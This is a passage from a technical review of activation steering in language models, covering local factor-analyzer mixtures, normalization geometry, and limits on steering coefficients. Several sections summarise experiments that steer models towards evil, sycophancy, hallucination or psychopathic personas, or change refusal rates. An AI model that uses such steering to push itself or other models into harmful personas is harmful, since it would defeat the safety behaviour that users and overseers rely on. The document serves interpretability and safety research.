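| Language | 58.9 / 56.8 | 56.0 / 57.0 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 / 57.6 | 53.0 / 54.0 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
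| MCQA | 64.9 / 65.6 | 77.9 / 74.3 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs on every task, but it had the advantage of being small and fitted to the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were large and general-purpose.

Locality may explain only part of this success. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer fitted to the whole space scored as well as the mixture. On MCQA, the single analyzer reached only about 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder tasks need local models. But it had only 25 or 50 directions in total, while the mixture had that many in each region. PCA and DAS also use the same directions everywhere, yet on MCQA, DAS beat the mixture in both models and PCA beat it in Llama. The single analyzer may have done poorly on MCQA because it had too few directions.

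Another test shows that local directions carry information within the mixture. When Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to the centres, Gemma's accuracy fell from 80% to 39% on MCQA, though it hardly changed on RAVEL.

To steer with the mixture, they moved the activation part of the way to a centre, replacing $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$. With SAEs, they added a feature's vector as usual. A language model rated continuations of "I think that" for fluency and for how well they expressed the target concept. At each method's best strength, the mixture's median score was about twice the SAEs' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, apart from layer 8. The mixture's text was slightly less fluent on average. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

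Each centre and each SAE feature had its own description, so the two methods were tested on different concepts. Part of the gap might arise because broad topics are easier to promote. The comparison also tests centres, not tangents. There is more direct evidence that moving an activation towards a centre works better than adding the centre to it. In Gemma, the mean score was 0.24 when the activation was moved towards the centre and 0.12 when the centre was added.

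### Belief manifolds and linear field probing

Topics such as superheroes have no numerical values to check a curve against, but *The Shape of Beliefs* studies a case with exact values. In its experiments, Llama 3.2 1B read lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as 533, 460, 689, 432. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution the list came from. The model had in effect inferred the mean and standard deviation, and the paper calls this inferred distribution a belief.

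As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. Varying the spread with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Other models that have a single token for each of these numbers showed similar shapes.

To read the mean from these activations, the researchers used *linear field probing*, which Yocum, Allen and colleagues developed in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* for concepts whose values form a space such as a line or a circle. A field probe has a separate direction $\Psi(v)$ for each value $v$ of the concept, and its estimate for an activation $x$ is the value with the highest inner product $\langle x, \Psi(v)\rangle$. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the activations, using nine means from 300 to 700, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 87% at layer 0 to 99%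 at layer 15, compared with 11% for guessing.

The readout directions turned gradually from one mean to the next. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 also became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, which the paper attributes to curvature. But activations on a straight line can produce both results. Let the activation for $t$ be $(1, t)$, with $t$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. The readout directions (−0.5, 1), (−2, 2) and (−4.5, 3) for these three values give the scores $t - 0.5$, $2t - 2$ and $3t - 4.5$, and the direction for the correct value always gives the highest score. These directions turn by 18 degrees and then by 11, although the activations lie on a straight line. A probe with its threshold between 1 and 2 also gives 2 and 3 the same label, so it gets half of that pair wrong. The measured shape of the activations is therefore better evidence of curvature than either result.

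### Steering the mean from 300 towards 700

The researchers then tried to shift the model's predicted distribution from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping its spread at 100. They took final-layer activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much larger. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

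The widening does not follow from the definition of a normal distribution. If the model's probabilities were exactly normal and its scores were plain inner products with the activation, the halfway point would average the logarithms of the two distributions. For a number $n$, this gives

$$-\frac{(n-300)^2 + (n-700)^2}{4 \times 100^2} = -\frac{(n-500)^2}{2 \times 100^2} + \text{constant},$$

which is a normal distribution with the intended mean and spread. The failure must therefore come from ways in which the real model departs from this ideal, such as the rescaling before the scores or the probabilities it gives to numbers far from the mean. This makes the experiment informative, because one could not have predicted the failure from the concept alone.

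Adding a single readout direction, the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300, also distorted the distribution. Moving gradually through the probe's directions kept the spread nearly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### The cost of many patches

Covering a circle of radius 1 takes 16 patches with a half-width of 0.2. A surface that bends equally in two dimensions takes about 256, and one that bends equally in five takes about a million. With only 32,000 regions and ten directions in each, the mixture for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 billion parameters, almost a fifth as many as the language model.

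The probabilities $R_k(x)$ show which region an activation belongs to, but not which local directions correspond across regions. The first direction in one region need not match the first in the next, so following a concept across a boundary requires more information, such as labels. SAE features can also serve as patches. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* points out that a group of features can reconstruct a curve that no single feature covers. Someone still has to find the group, however.

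In the experiment with normal distributions, the researchers ordered the patches by their known means. They hoped to get the whole surface of means and spreads by adding the displacements along its two curves, but the result did not match activations measured away from those curves. Without such a shortcut, covering ten values of each quantity requires sampling 100 combinations instead of 19.

A mixture with one patch per activation would have zero error on its training data, so Shafran and colleagues measured how well their mixtures reconstructed 10 million held-out activations from Wikipedia. The error fell as they added patches, and k-means with the same number of centres had an error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. The local directions therefore capture variation beyond the training sample. But more patches would also reduce the error on a flat cloud of points, so a good reconstruction does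 not establish curvature. The comparison between the straight and curved steering paths is stronger evidence of curvature, though it covers a single numerical task.

The mixture can reconstruct only the kinds of activation in its training data. Shafran and colleagues warn that it may assign an unfamiliar activation to the nearest region even when no region fits. The reconstruction error is then high. Adding regions does not guarantee a better fit in parts of activation space that the training data does not cover.

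## How normalization layers put activations on a sphere

The weekday circle and the curve of character counts are specific to those concepts, but transformers also have a step, called *normalization*, that curves every path an activation can take. The model rescales a copy of the activation to a standard size before each attention layer and each MLP, and again before scoring the next token. As a result, each further increase in a steering coefficient eventually has less effect than the one before.

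### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common versions to make training faster and more stable. *LayerNorm* subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the activation's $d$ entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Training sets the *gain* $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little. Their *RMSNorm* leaves that step out and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

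$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2} = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

In tests, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7 to 64%. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 use it (Vu and Nguyen, *Angular Steering*, 2025).

Before applying the gain, RMSNorm rescales each nonzero activation $h$ to $\sqrt d\,h/\|h\|$, which has length $\sqrt d$. This projects the activations onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, or 64 for activations with 4,096 entries. For example, (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13), which has length $\sqrt 2$. The activation (6, 8) gives the same result because it points in the same direction.

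The gain then stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid with half-axes of length $\sqrt d\,|\gamma_i|$, as Zhang, Su and colleagues show in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026). With a gain of (2, 1), the example becomes (1.70, 1.13). The gain is the same for every input, so the ellipsoid is the sphere in rescaled coordinates. The model next multiplies by a matrix, and one could fold the gain into that matrix without changing the output.

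*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that subtracting the mean removes the activation's component along the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$. LayerNorm then rescales what remains to length $\sqrt d$. For example, the activation (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3 and becomes (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) before the gain and bias. Adding 10 to every entry, or doubling every entry, leaves that result unchanged. LayerNorm thus discards both the mean and the length, while RMSNorm discards only the length.

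### The Jacobian of the projection

To see what a small push does, write $f(h) = \sqrt d\,h/\|h\|$ and $u = h/\|h\|$. A small change $\delta$ alters the length of $h$ by $u^\top\delta$, so the quotient rule gives

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) \approx \sqrt d\left(\frac{\delta}{\|h\|} - \frac{h\,(u^\top\delta)}{\|h\|^2}\right) = \frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\,(I - uu^\top)\,\delta.$$

The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of $\delta$ that points along the activation, so a push in that direction doesn't change the normalized state. The factor $\sqrt d/\|h\|$ scales the remaining part, so the same push has less effect on a longer activation. If $d$ is 4,096, a push of 10 at right angles to the activation moves the normalized state by about 6.4 units when the activation has length 100, and by about 3.2 units when it has length 200.

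Removing one direction out of thousands usually matters little. A random push in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the activation, so removing the part along the activation leaves almost all of the push intact. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) tested this in untrained networks by treating the length as a constant during differentiation, as Golden does for his detached Jacobian. The Jacobian of the whole network lost its independent directions at the same rate whether or not the length was held constant. For a push along the activation, however, holding the length constant wrongly predicts that adding 10 to a length of 100 makes the normalized state 10% longer.

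The approximation error grows with the square of the push. For a push of length $a$ at right angles to the activation, the error as a share of the predicted change is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+t^2}-1}{t} \approx \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = \frac{a}{\|h\|}.$$

With a tolerance of 10%, the linear range is therefore about a fifth of the activation's length. The formula for the linear range of a curve, $2\varepsilon/k$, gives the same answer because a sphere of radius $\|h\|$ has curvature $1/\|h\|$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses this derivative to predict how steering before an MLP changes its output, and recommends small pushes for the same reason.

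### Why large coefficients saturate

Suppose an activation has length 100 and we add $a$ times a unit vector at right angles to it. The two form the sides of a right triangle, so the activation turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{a}{100}\right).$$

The table compares this angle with the angle the activation would turn through if it kept turning at its initial rate. The last column shows how much of the original activation remains in the normalized state.

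| $a$ | Angle turned | Angle at the initial rate | Original remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 99.5% |
| 20 | 11.3° | 11.5° | 98% |
| 50 | 26.6° | 28.6° | 89% |
| 100 | 45° | 57.3° | 71% |
| 200 | 63.4° | 114.6° | 45% |
| 1,000 | 84.3° | 573° | 10% |

The first 100 units turn the activation by 45 degrees, and the next 900 turn it by only 39 more. The angle never reaches 90 degrees, but as $a$ grows, the normalized state approaches $\sqrt d$ times the added direction, and the original content shrinks toward zero.

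This happens to every input, so different texts also become harder to tell apart. Take two activations of length 100 that are at right angles to each other and to the steering vector. After we add 100 units to both, they are 60 degrees apart. After 1,000 units, they are 8 degrees apart, and the next block receives nearly the same input from both texts. (How soon this makes a model's text incoherent is an empirical matter, and depends on more than this one step.)

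Real steering vectors are rarely at exact right angles to an activation. If the angle between them is $\phi$, a push of length $a$ turns an activation of length $r$ by

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{a\sin\phi}{r + a\cos\phi}\right),$$

with 180 degrees added when the denominator is negative. With $r = 100$ and $a = 50$, the turn is 19 degrees for $\phi = 60°$, 27 degrees for $\phi = 90°$ and 30 degrees for $\phi = 120°$. However large the push, the total turn stays below $\phi$. One fixed steering vector with one fixed coefficient therefore turns different tokens by different amounts, even if all their activations have the same length.

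### The stream keeps its length

So far we have followed only the copy of the activation that a block reads. In most current models, nothing normalizes the residual stream between blocks. Each block computes its output from the normalized copy and adds it to the original, in an arrangement called *Pre-Norm*:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

The length of the stream still matters because it determines how far later blocks can turn the activation. If the stream has length 100 after steering and the remaining blocks together add 50 units at right angles to it, they turn it by 27 degrees. If steering had brought the length to 1,000, the same 50 units would turn it by only 3 degrees. A large push therefore overwrites most of the content and is also hard for later layers to undo.

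A push along the activation can also change the final prediction, even though the Jacobian of the first normalization maps this push to zero. Doubling the activation's length from 100 to 200 leaves the next block's input unchanged, but if the later blocks' outputs stay the same, they turn the activation by 14 degrees instead of 27.

The stream tends to get longer with depth even without steering. At the start of training, each block adds an output of roughly fixed size, nearly at right angles to the stream. Everett shows that the stream's length then grows with the square root of the number of blocks. After four additions of length 1, each at right angles to the stream, the stream has length 2 and the next addition turns it by 27 degrees. After a hundred, it has length 10 and the next addition turns it by 5.7 degrees. Everett suggests that these smaller turns help explain why deleting a single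 deep layer from a trained language model often does little harm. Growth in trained models need not follow a square root, and Vu and Nguyen describe it as exponential.

Because of this growth, a steering coefficient tuned at one layer can be far too small or too large at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the strength as a fraction of each activation's length, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Adding a steering vector at right angles to the activation then rotates the activation by 0 to 45 degrees at any layer.

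Some designs keep the stream itself on a sphere. The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream after every addition, which is called *Post-Norm*. Zhang, Su and colleagues instead make each block rotate the stream without changing its length. In one of their variants, the angle is the arctangent of the step's length divided by the stream's length, so a step as long as the stream rotates it by 45 degrees. An earlier method, GeoNorm, rotates it by 57 degrees for the same step because its angle is proportional to the step's length. The arctangent variant reached the lowest validation loss in their medium and large test models, though these were small by current standards, with at most 36 layers.

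### How similar activation lengths are within a layer

Activations at a given layer of a Pre-Norm stream often have nearly the same length, although nothing forces them to. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of last-token activations in eight models on 5,918 pairs of questions and answers. After the first three layers, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean) never exceeded 8.5% in six of the models, but in some layers it reached 12.8% in Gemma 2 2B and 14.6% in GPT-OSS-20B. It was also higher in the first three layers of several models, reaching 16.5% in Falcon 7B.

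If the standard deviation of activation length is 8.5% of the mean, and the mean is 100, activations one standard deviation below and above the mean have lengths of 91.5 and 108.5. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 rotates them by 6.2 and 5.3 degrees, so the same coefficient has roughly the same effect on both. But all these activations come from the last token of short texts about the same 817 questions, so their lengths probably vary less than they would across all tokens of all texts.

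Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured activation lengths across ten collections of text in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* and found clearer exceptions. Lengths were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in most layers of Gemma 2 9B. They suspect that Gemma's additional normalization, which also rescales each block's output, causes this variation, but they did not test it. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt, which acts as an *attention sink* (a position that attracts a lot of attention whatever it contains), also had its own distribution of lengths. A steering coefficient chosen for ordinary tokens may therefore turn the first token's activation by a very different angle.

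Linear methods can work despite normalization partly because activations at a given layer have similar lengths. If all activations at a layer have length 100, normalization multiplies each of them by the same number, so a concept that is linear in the residual stream stays linear in the next block's input. The nonlinearity appears when an activation's length changes, as it does after adding a large vector.

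Activations can have similar lengths without being spread around a sphere. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 100 and a varying vector of length 10 at right angles to it. Every activation then has a length of about 100.5 and lies within 6 degrees of the shared vector, so they all sit on a patch of the sphere small enough to be almost flat.

### Curvature from the architecture and curvature from the concept

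Normalization can make a linear concept look curved. If the activations for a concept's values lie on a straight line in the stream, that line and the origin define a plane, and normalization projects the line onto an arc where this plane cuts the sphere. The arc is part of a *great circle*, the largest circle on a sphere, and has a curvature of $1/\sqrt d$. Such an arc arises for any concept, so it is not evidence of how the model represents a particular one.

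These arcs differ in two ways from concepts that are curved in the stream itself. A projected straight line fits in two dimensions, whereas the curve of character counts needed six. The projected line also covers less than half of a great circle, however long the original line is, so it can never close into a loop. Modell and colleagues found loops of dates and colours in embedding vectors that all have length 1. Any path through those vectors must bend, but their equal length alone would not close the path into a loop.

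For a curve on a sphere of radius $R$, we can separate the two contributions. The total curvature $k$ satisfies

$$k^2 = \frac{1}{R^2} + k_g^2,$$

where $k_g$ is the *geodesic curvature*, the rate at which the curve turns within the surface of the sphere. A great circle has $k_g = 0$. Suppose the weekdays form a circle of radius 10 around a shared vector of length 100, at right angles to it. They then lie on a sphere of radius 100.5. Their total curvature is 1/10, and the sphere accounts for only 1% of its square. At a tolerance of 10%, the linear range is 2 units along the weekday circle but 20 units along a great circle. A steering coefficient can be well within the range that normalization allows and still be far too large for the concept.

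If steering along a straight line takes an activation off the weekday circle, normalization does not put it back. Halfway along the chord from Monday to Thursday, the activation is 2.23 units from the circle's centre instead of 10. Rescaling it to the length of an ordinary weekday activation increases this distance only to 2.24. The rescaled activation is on the sphere but still far from any day of the week. Steering methods that rotate activations keep them on the sphere, but a rotation towards a fixed direction follows a great circle, which can also leave the weekday circle.

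## How far a steering vector can be scaled

A push can be small enough to treat the normalization step and the concept's curve as approximately linear, but still too large for the later layers to respond in proportion. The derivatives of the output at the starting activation give an estimate of how large the push can be before the response stops being proportional.

### The linear range from two derivatives

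Let $F(h)$ be a number that the later layers compute from the activation $h$, such as the score of one token. Adding a steering vector $v$ with coefficient $\alpha$ gives

$$F(h+\alpha v) = F(h) + \alpha F' + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}F'' + \dots$$

Here $F'$ is the slope of $F$ along $v$ at the starting activation, and $F''$ is the rate at which that slope changes. A linear prediction keeps only the term $\alpha F'$. For positive $\alpha$, the second-order term stays below a fraction $t$ of the linear one while $\alpha^2|F''|/2 < t\,\alpha|F'|$, which means

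$$\alpha < \frac{2t\,|F'|}{|F''|}.$$

In the cat-and-happy model, both derivatives of the product are 2 at the neutral cat text, so a 10% tolerance gives the limit of 0.2 found earlier.

If $v$ has length 1, the ratio $|F''|/|F'|$ has the same role as the curvature $k$ in the range for a bent path, $2\varepsilon/k$. A range can therefore be short because the response bends sharply or because its slope is small.

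### Straight in log-odds, bent in probability

The range also depends on the scale used to measure the output. The *log-odds* of an outcome with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a steering vector raises the log-odds of an answer by exactly 1 for each unit of the coefficient, and the answer starts with a probability of 0.10. The slope of the probability at that point is $p(1-p) = 0.09$, so the tangent predicts a gain of 0.09 per unit.

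| Coefficient | Log-odds | Probability | Tangent's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −1.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The log-odds change linearly with the coefficient, so their linear range is unlimited. The probability first rises faster than its tangent and then flattens out below 1, while the tangent passes 1 just after a coefficient of 10. The linear range of the probability is $2t/|1-2p|$, which is a coefficient of only 0.25 at a tolerance $t$ of 10%.

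Starting from a probability of 0.5, the same formula gives an infinite range, because the second derivative is zero there. But the probability can't rise in a straight line for long, and including the third derivative reduces the range to about 1.1. A test that uses only the second derivative can miss this nonlinearity.

### A derivative test on eight models

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a test of this kind to the model's loss. Its limit on the coefficient, introduced earlier, includes the third derivative. With first, second and third derivatives $g$, $q$ and $r$ and tolerance $\tau$, solving for the largest coefficient gives

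$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{-3|q| + \sqrt{9q^2 + 24\,\tau\,|g|\,|r|}}{2|r|}.$$

If $g$ and $q$ are 1, $r$ is 3 and the tolerance is 0.5, the limit is 0.62. Without the third derivative, the limit would be 1.

The experiment covered six transformers with 160 million to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Pythia families, and two small Mamba models, which use a different architecture. Each model was tested on 120 inputs, using directions from seven methods and a random direction for comparison. For each direction and input, the limit was computed at a tolerance of 0.5, and the activation was then pushed until the response stopped being linear. In the cases the experiment could resolve, the predicted and observed failure points had correlations of 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model.

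By a coefficient of 1, the response had usually stopped being linear. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, between 52% and 100% of inputs failed the linearity test, with a median of 92%. At the same coefficient, attribution patching, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of changing an activation without rerunning the model, captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect.

A vector can count toward these failure rates while the concept still responds to the push. The loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct token. If that token's log-odds change in proportion to the push, the second-order range for the loss is $2t/p$ in units of log-odds, where $t$ is the tolerance. With $p = 0.9$ and $t = 0.5$, that is about 1.1 units, so a push that moves the log-odds of a likely token by 3 fails the test even though the log-odds respond linearly.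 The 92% also depends on the lengths of the vectors, since a coefficient of 1 is a larger push for a longer vector.

The formula sets the limit too low when the second- and third-order terms cancel. It also gave poor coefficients on a benchmark where the model must forget dangerous knowledge but keep its general abilities. The standard recipe, which uses a fixed strength, succeeded at 3 to 54 times the formula's limit, depending on the tolerance. The formula's coefficients removed less of the knowledge and still damaged the model's abilities too much at every tolerance tested.

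The formula did better in steering a chat model towards evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where the author compared coefficients computed for each prompt with the strongest fixed one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the computed coefficient better in both effect and coherence on 37 of 45 prompts, but Mistral 7B did so on only 21. An intervention can thus work outside the linear range and can be unsafe inside it, though the formula helps predict where proportionality ends.

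### Dose-response curves for personas

If steering shifts log-odds in proportion to the coefficient, a plot of behaviour against the coefficient should be S-shaped. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests this with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The researchers steered it with a difference of means and also put up to 128 example questions in the prompt, answered as the persona would answer them. They modelled the probability $p$ of an answer that fits the persona as

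$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\alpha + b + \gamma N^{\kappa},$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponent $\kappa$ is below 1, so each further example adds less than the last.

The curves were S-shaped, and predictions for coefficients left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The fit was about as good for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The nearly straight stretch between coefficients of −1 and 1 is the middle of the S, where probability and log-odds both change steadily. The equation also implies that the effect of the same change in log-odds depends on the starting probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

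The equation fits well over a limited range of steering coefficients, which the researchers chose because behaviour changed steadily within it. The range was −3 to 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. With much larger coefficients, the share of answers that fitted the persona fell back to 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. In a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength. The equation describes averages over many prompts, and individual inputs can respond differently.

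### Telling three causes of failure apart

Saturation can't explain the return to 50%, because a saturated response stays at its maximum. A large coefficient can cause at least two other problems, which have different observable effects.

| Cause | Log-odds as the coefficient grows | Text | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response saturates | Keep rising while the probability levels off | Stays coherent and still fits the prompt | Plot log-odds instead of probability |
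| The activation leaves the manifold | Can bend either way, at a distance that depends on the concept's curve | Can go wrong after a small turn of the activation | Measure the distance to ordinary activations, or reach the same value along the curve |
| Normalization erases the original content | Level off as the activation turns towards the steering vector | Becomes alike for unrelated prompts | Compare the normalized activations of unrelated prompts |

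The weekday circle from the last section illustrates the difference between the second and third causes. The circle has a radius of 10 and is centred on a shared vector of length 100. Pushing Monday's activation 10 units to the centre turns it by less than 6 degrees, so normalization preserves nearly all of its other content, but the activation no longer indicates any particular day. A concept that lies on a straight line can remain intact after a push of 1,000 units, even though the rest of the text's content shrinks to a tenth of its original share. The arctangent formula for the turn predicts this shrinkage from the lengths alone.

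The personas could have returned to 50% because the model had lost the content of the question or because its activations had left the manifold. The answer that fits the persona was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model that had lost the question and always answered yes would score 50%, as would one that answered at random because its activations were unlike any in training. Checking whether the answers still depended on the statement would detect the loss of content, but finding out whether the activations had left the manifold before that would require examining the activations themselves.

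### Coherence against the coefficient

Measuring only the target behaviour can hide the steering strength at which the text becomes incoherent. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) steers models away from toxic language with two feedback controllers. A feedback controller measures the activation at each layer and adjusts the steering to bring the activation closer to a target. The target is a value $\lambda$ for the activation's projection on the difference-of-means direction, in units of the length of that difference. The simpler controller, S-PID, uses only the measured gap from the target, while A-LQR also uses Jacobians to predict how a change at one layer will affect later layers.

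The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 1B on highly toxic prompts. "Varied" is the share of distinct word pairs in the output, which drops when a model repeats itself.

| Target $\lambda$ | S-PID: toxic | S-PID: varied | A-LQR: toxic | A-LQR: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.7% | 66% | 43.7% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 17.7% | 64% | 19.6% | 55% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 60% | 13.4% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 40% | 6.9% | 54% |
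| 2 | 0.3% | 13% | 2.8% | 53% |
| 2.5 | – | – | 0.8% | 48% |

S-PID at a target of 2 has the best toxicity score in the table, but its text was so repetitive that Skifstad and colleagues marked the score as degraded. The target at which text degrades also depends on the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, S-PID at the same target still produced 60% distinct pairs.

Some text is incoherent without any steering, so a comparison needs an unsteered baseline. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B continues a Joseph Conrad novella from its own output while being steered between calm and storm. A language model judged 50% of unsteered passages and 65% of passages with ordinary steering to be degenerate, meaning incoherent, off the story, or in the voice of an AI assistant. A linear probe for storminess could give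 a high score to a passage that had broken down, so the researchers had a second model rate coherence when they chose coefficients.

None of these measurements gives the push as a share of the activation's length, which would make them easier to compare. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Look Before You Steer*. They steered with the vectors of individual sparse autoencoder features and discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as degenerate. In Gemma 2 2B, coherence collapsed at layer 24, where activations were about 188 long, compared with about 75 at layer 22. They suggest that the longer activations made the push about 2.5 times as strong for the same coefficient.

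That explanation is hard to reconcile with normalization, since the turn depends on the push divided by the activation's length. This ratio is the same at both layers if the push scales with the length, and smaller at layer 24 if the push is fixed. The paper's description fits either reading, but the resulting turns differ greatly. The median feature at layer 22 needed a coefficient of 3. With a feature vector of length 1, a fixed push would be 4% of the activation's length and turn it by about 2 degrees. A scaled push would be three times the activation's length and turn it by up to 72 degrees if the two are at right angles.

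### Predicting the coefficient a feature needs

A linear range sets a maximum coefficient, but a feature also needs a minimum coefficient to have a useful effect. Khan and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the feature vectors predicts that minimum. For each feature, they found the smallest of eight coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

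Features whose vectors had a higher average cosine with their 50 nearest neighbours in the autoencoder tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between this average and the minimum coefficient was strongest in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 (−0.55), weaker in Llama 3.1 8B (about −0.2), and close to zero among the Qwen3 8B features that responded to steering.

A push along one vector also moves the activation along neighbouring vectors. If a neighbour has a cosine of 0.2 with the steered vector, a push of 3 units moves the activation 0.6 units in the neighbour's direction. If the neighbours promote refusal too, their effects add up. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times better aligned with the average refusal direction than the neighbours of other features.

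This ranks the features but does not give the coefficient itself. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variance in the minimum coefficient, partly because the grid of coefficients was coarse. Most features in the 2B model needed 2, 3 or 5. The keyword search used to count refusals also found only 57.5% of those that an independent judge identified.

The same experiment tests how well the effect of a small coefficient predicts the effect of a large one. If the refusal rate rose in proportion to the coefficient, its rise at a coefficient of 1 would determine the coefficient at which the rise reached 10 percentage points. For the 89 responsive features of a larger autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between these two quantities was only −0.34, weaker than the −0.44 for the neighbours' cosine. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because with 100 prompts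 a single refusal changes the rate by one percentage point.

### Layers that are nearly linear one at a time

Skifstad and colleagues conclude that each transformer layer is well approximated by a linear model, even though the results above make large pushes look very nonlinear. They treat a layer as a function from the last token's activation to that token's activation one layer later. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they computed this function's Jacobian for 50 prompts and compared the Jacobians using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, even for unrelated prompts, but were lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 for prompts on the same topic. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 3B and two Llama models.

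The score compares the directions and sizes of the Jacobians' largest outputs, but not the pushes that produce them. Suppose one Jacobian maps a push (x, y) to (3x, 0) and another maps it to (3y, 0). Their largest outputs have the same direction and size, so the score is 1, but a push of (1, 0) has a strong effect through the first Jacobian and none through the second. A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for one linear model to work across prompts.

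To bound the error, Skifstad and colleagues assume that the part of a layer's response that the Jacobian misses has length at most $\frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ for a change $\delta$ in the activation. The number $L$ measures how sharply the layer bends. With $L = 0.01$, the possible error grows like this:

| Length of the change | Largest error | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
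| 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% |

They estimated $L$ for each layer from runs of the steered model, and in ten test runs the activations stayed within the resulting bound at every layer. This confirms the bound, but even a layer that bends sharply would satisfy a bound with a large enough $L$. They report the deviation relative to the size of the activations, which makes it look smaller because most of an activation passes through a layer unchanged. For example, if a layer's output is a tenth as long as the activation it is added to, predicting no output at all gives an error of only 10%.

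The steering results are better evidence. A-LQR computes its Jacobians once, at average activations, and reuses them for every prompt. In Llama 3 8B, it cut toxic outputs from 5.1% to 0.1% with no loss on a general knowledge test. But A-LQR also corrects its errors at each layer, so this result doesn't show that the linear predictions alone were accurate. S-PID, which uses no Jacobians, reduced toxicity more than A-LQR did at low and moderate targets. The Jacobians seem to have helped mainly at high targets, where the quality of A-LQR's text declined less.

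### How small errors add up

Even a good linear model of each layer can add up to a poor model of the network. Skifstad and colleagues bound the deviation $\delta_k$ from the planned activation at layer $k$ by

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \frac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\right).$$

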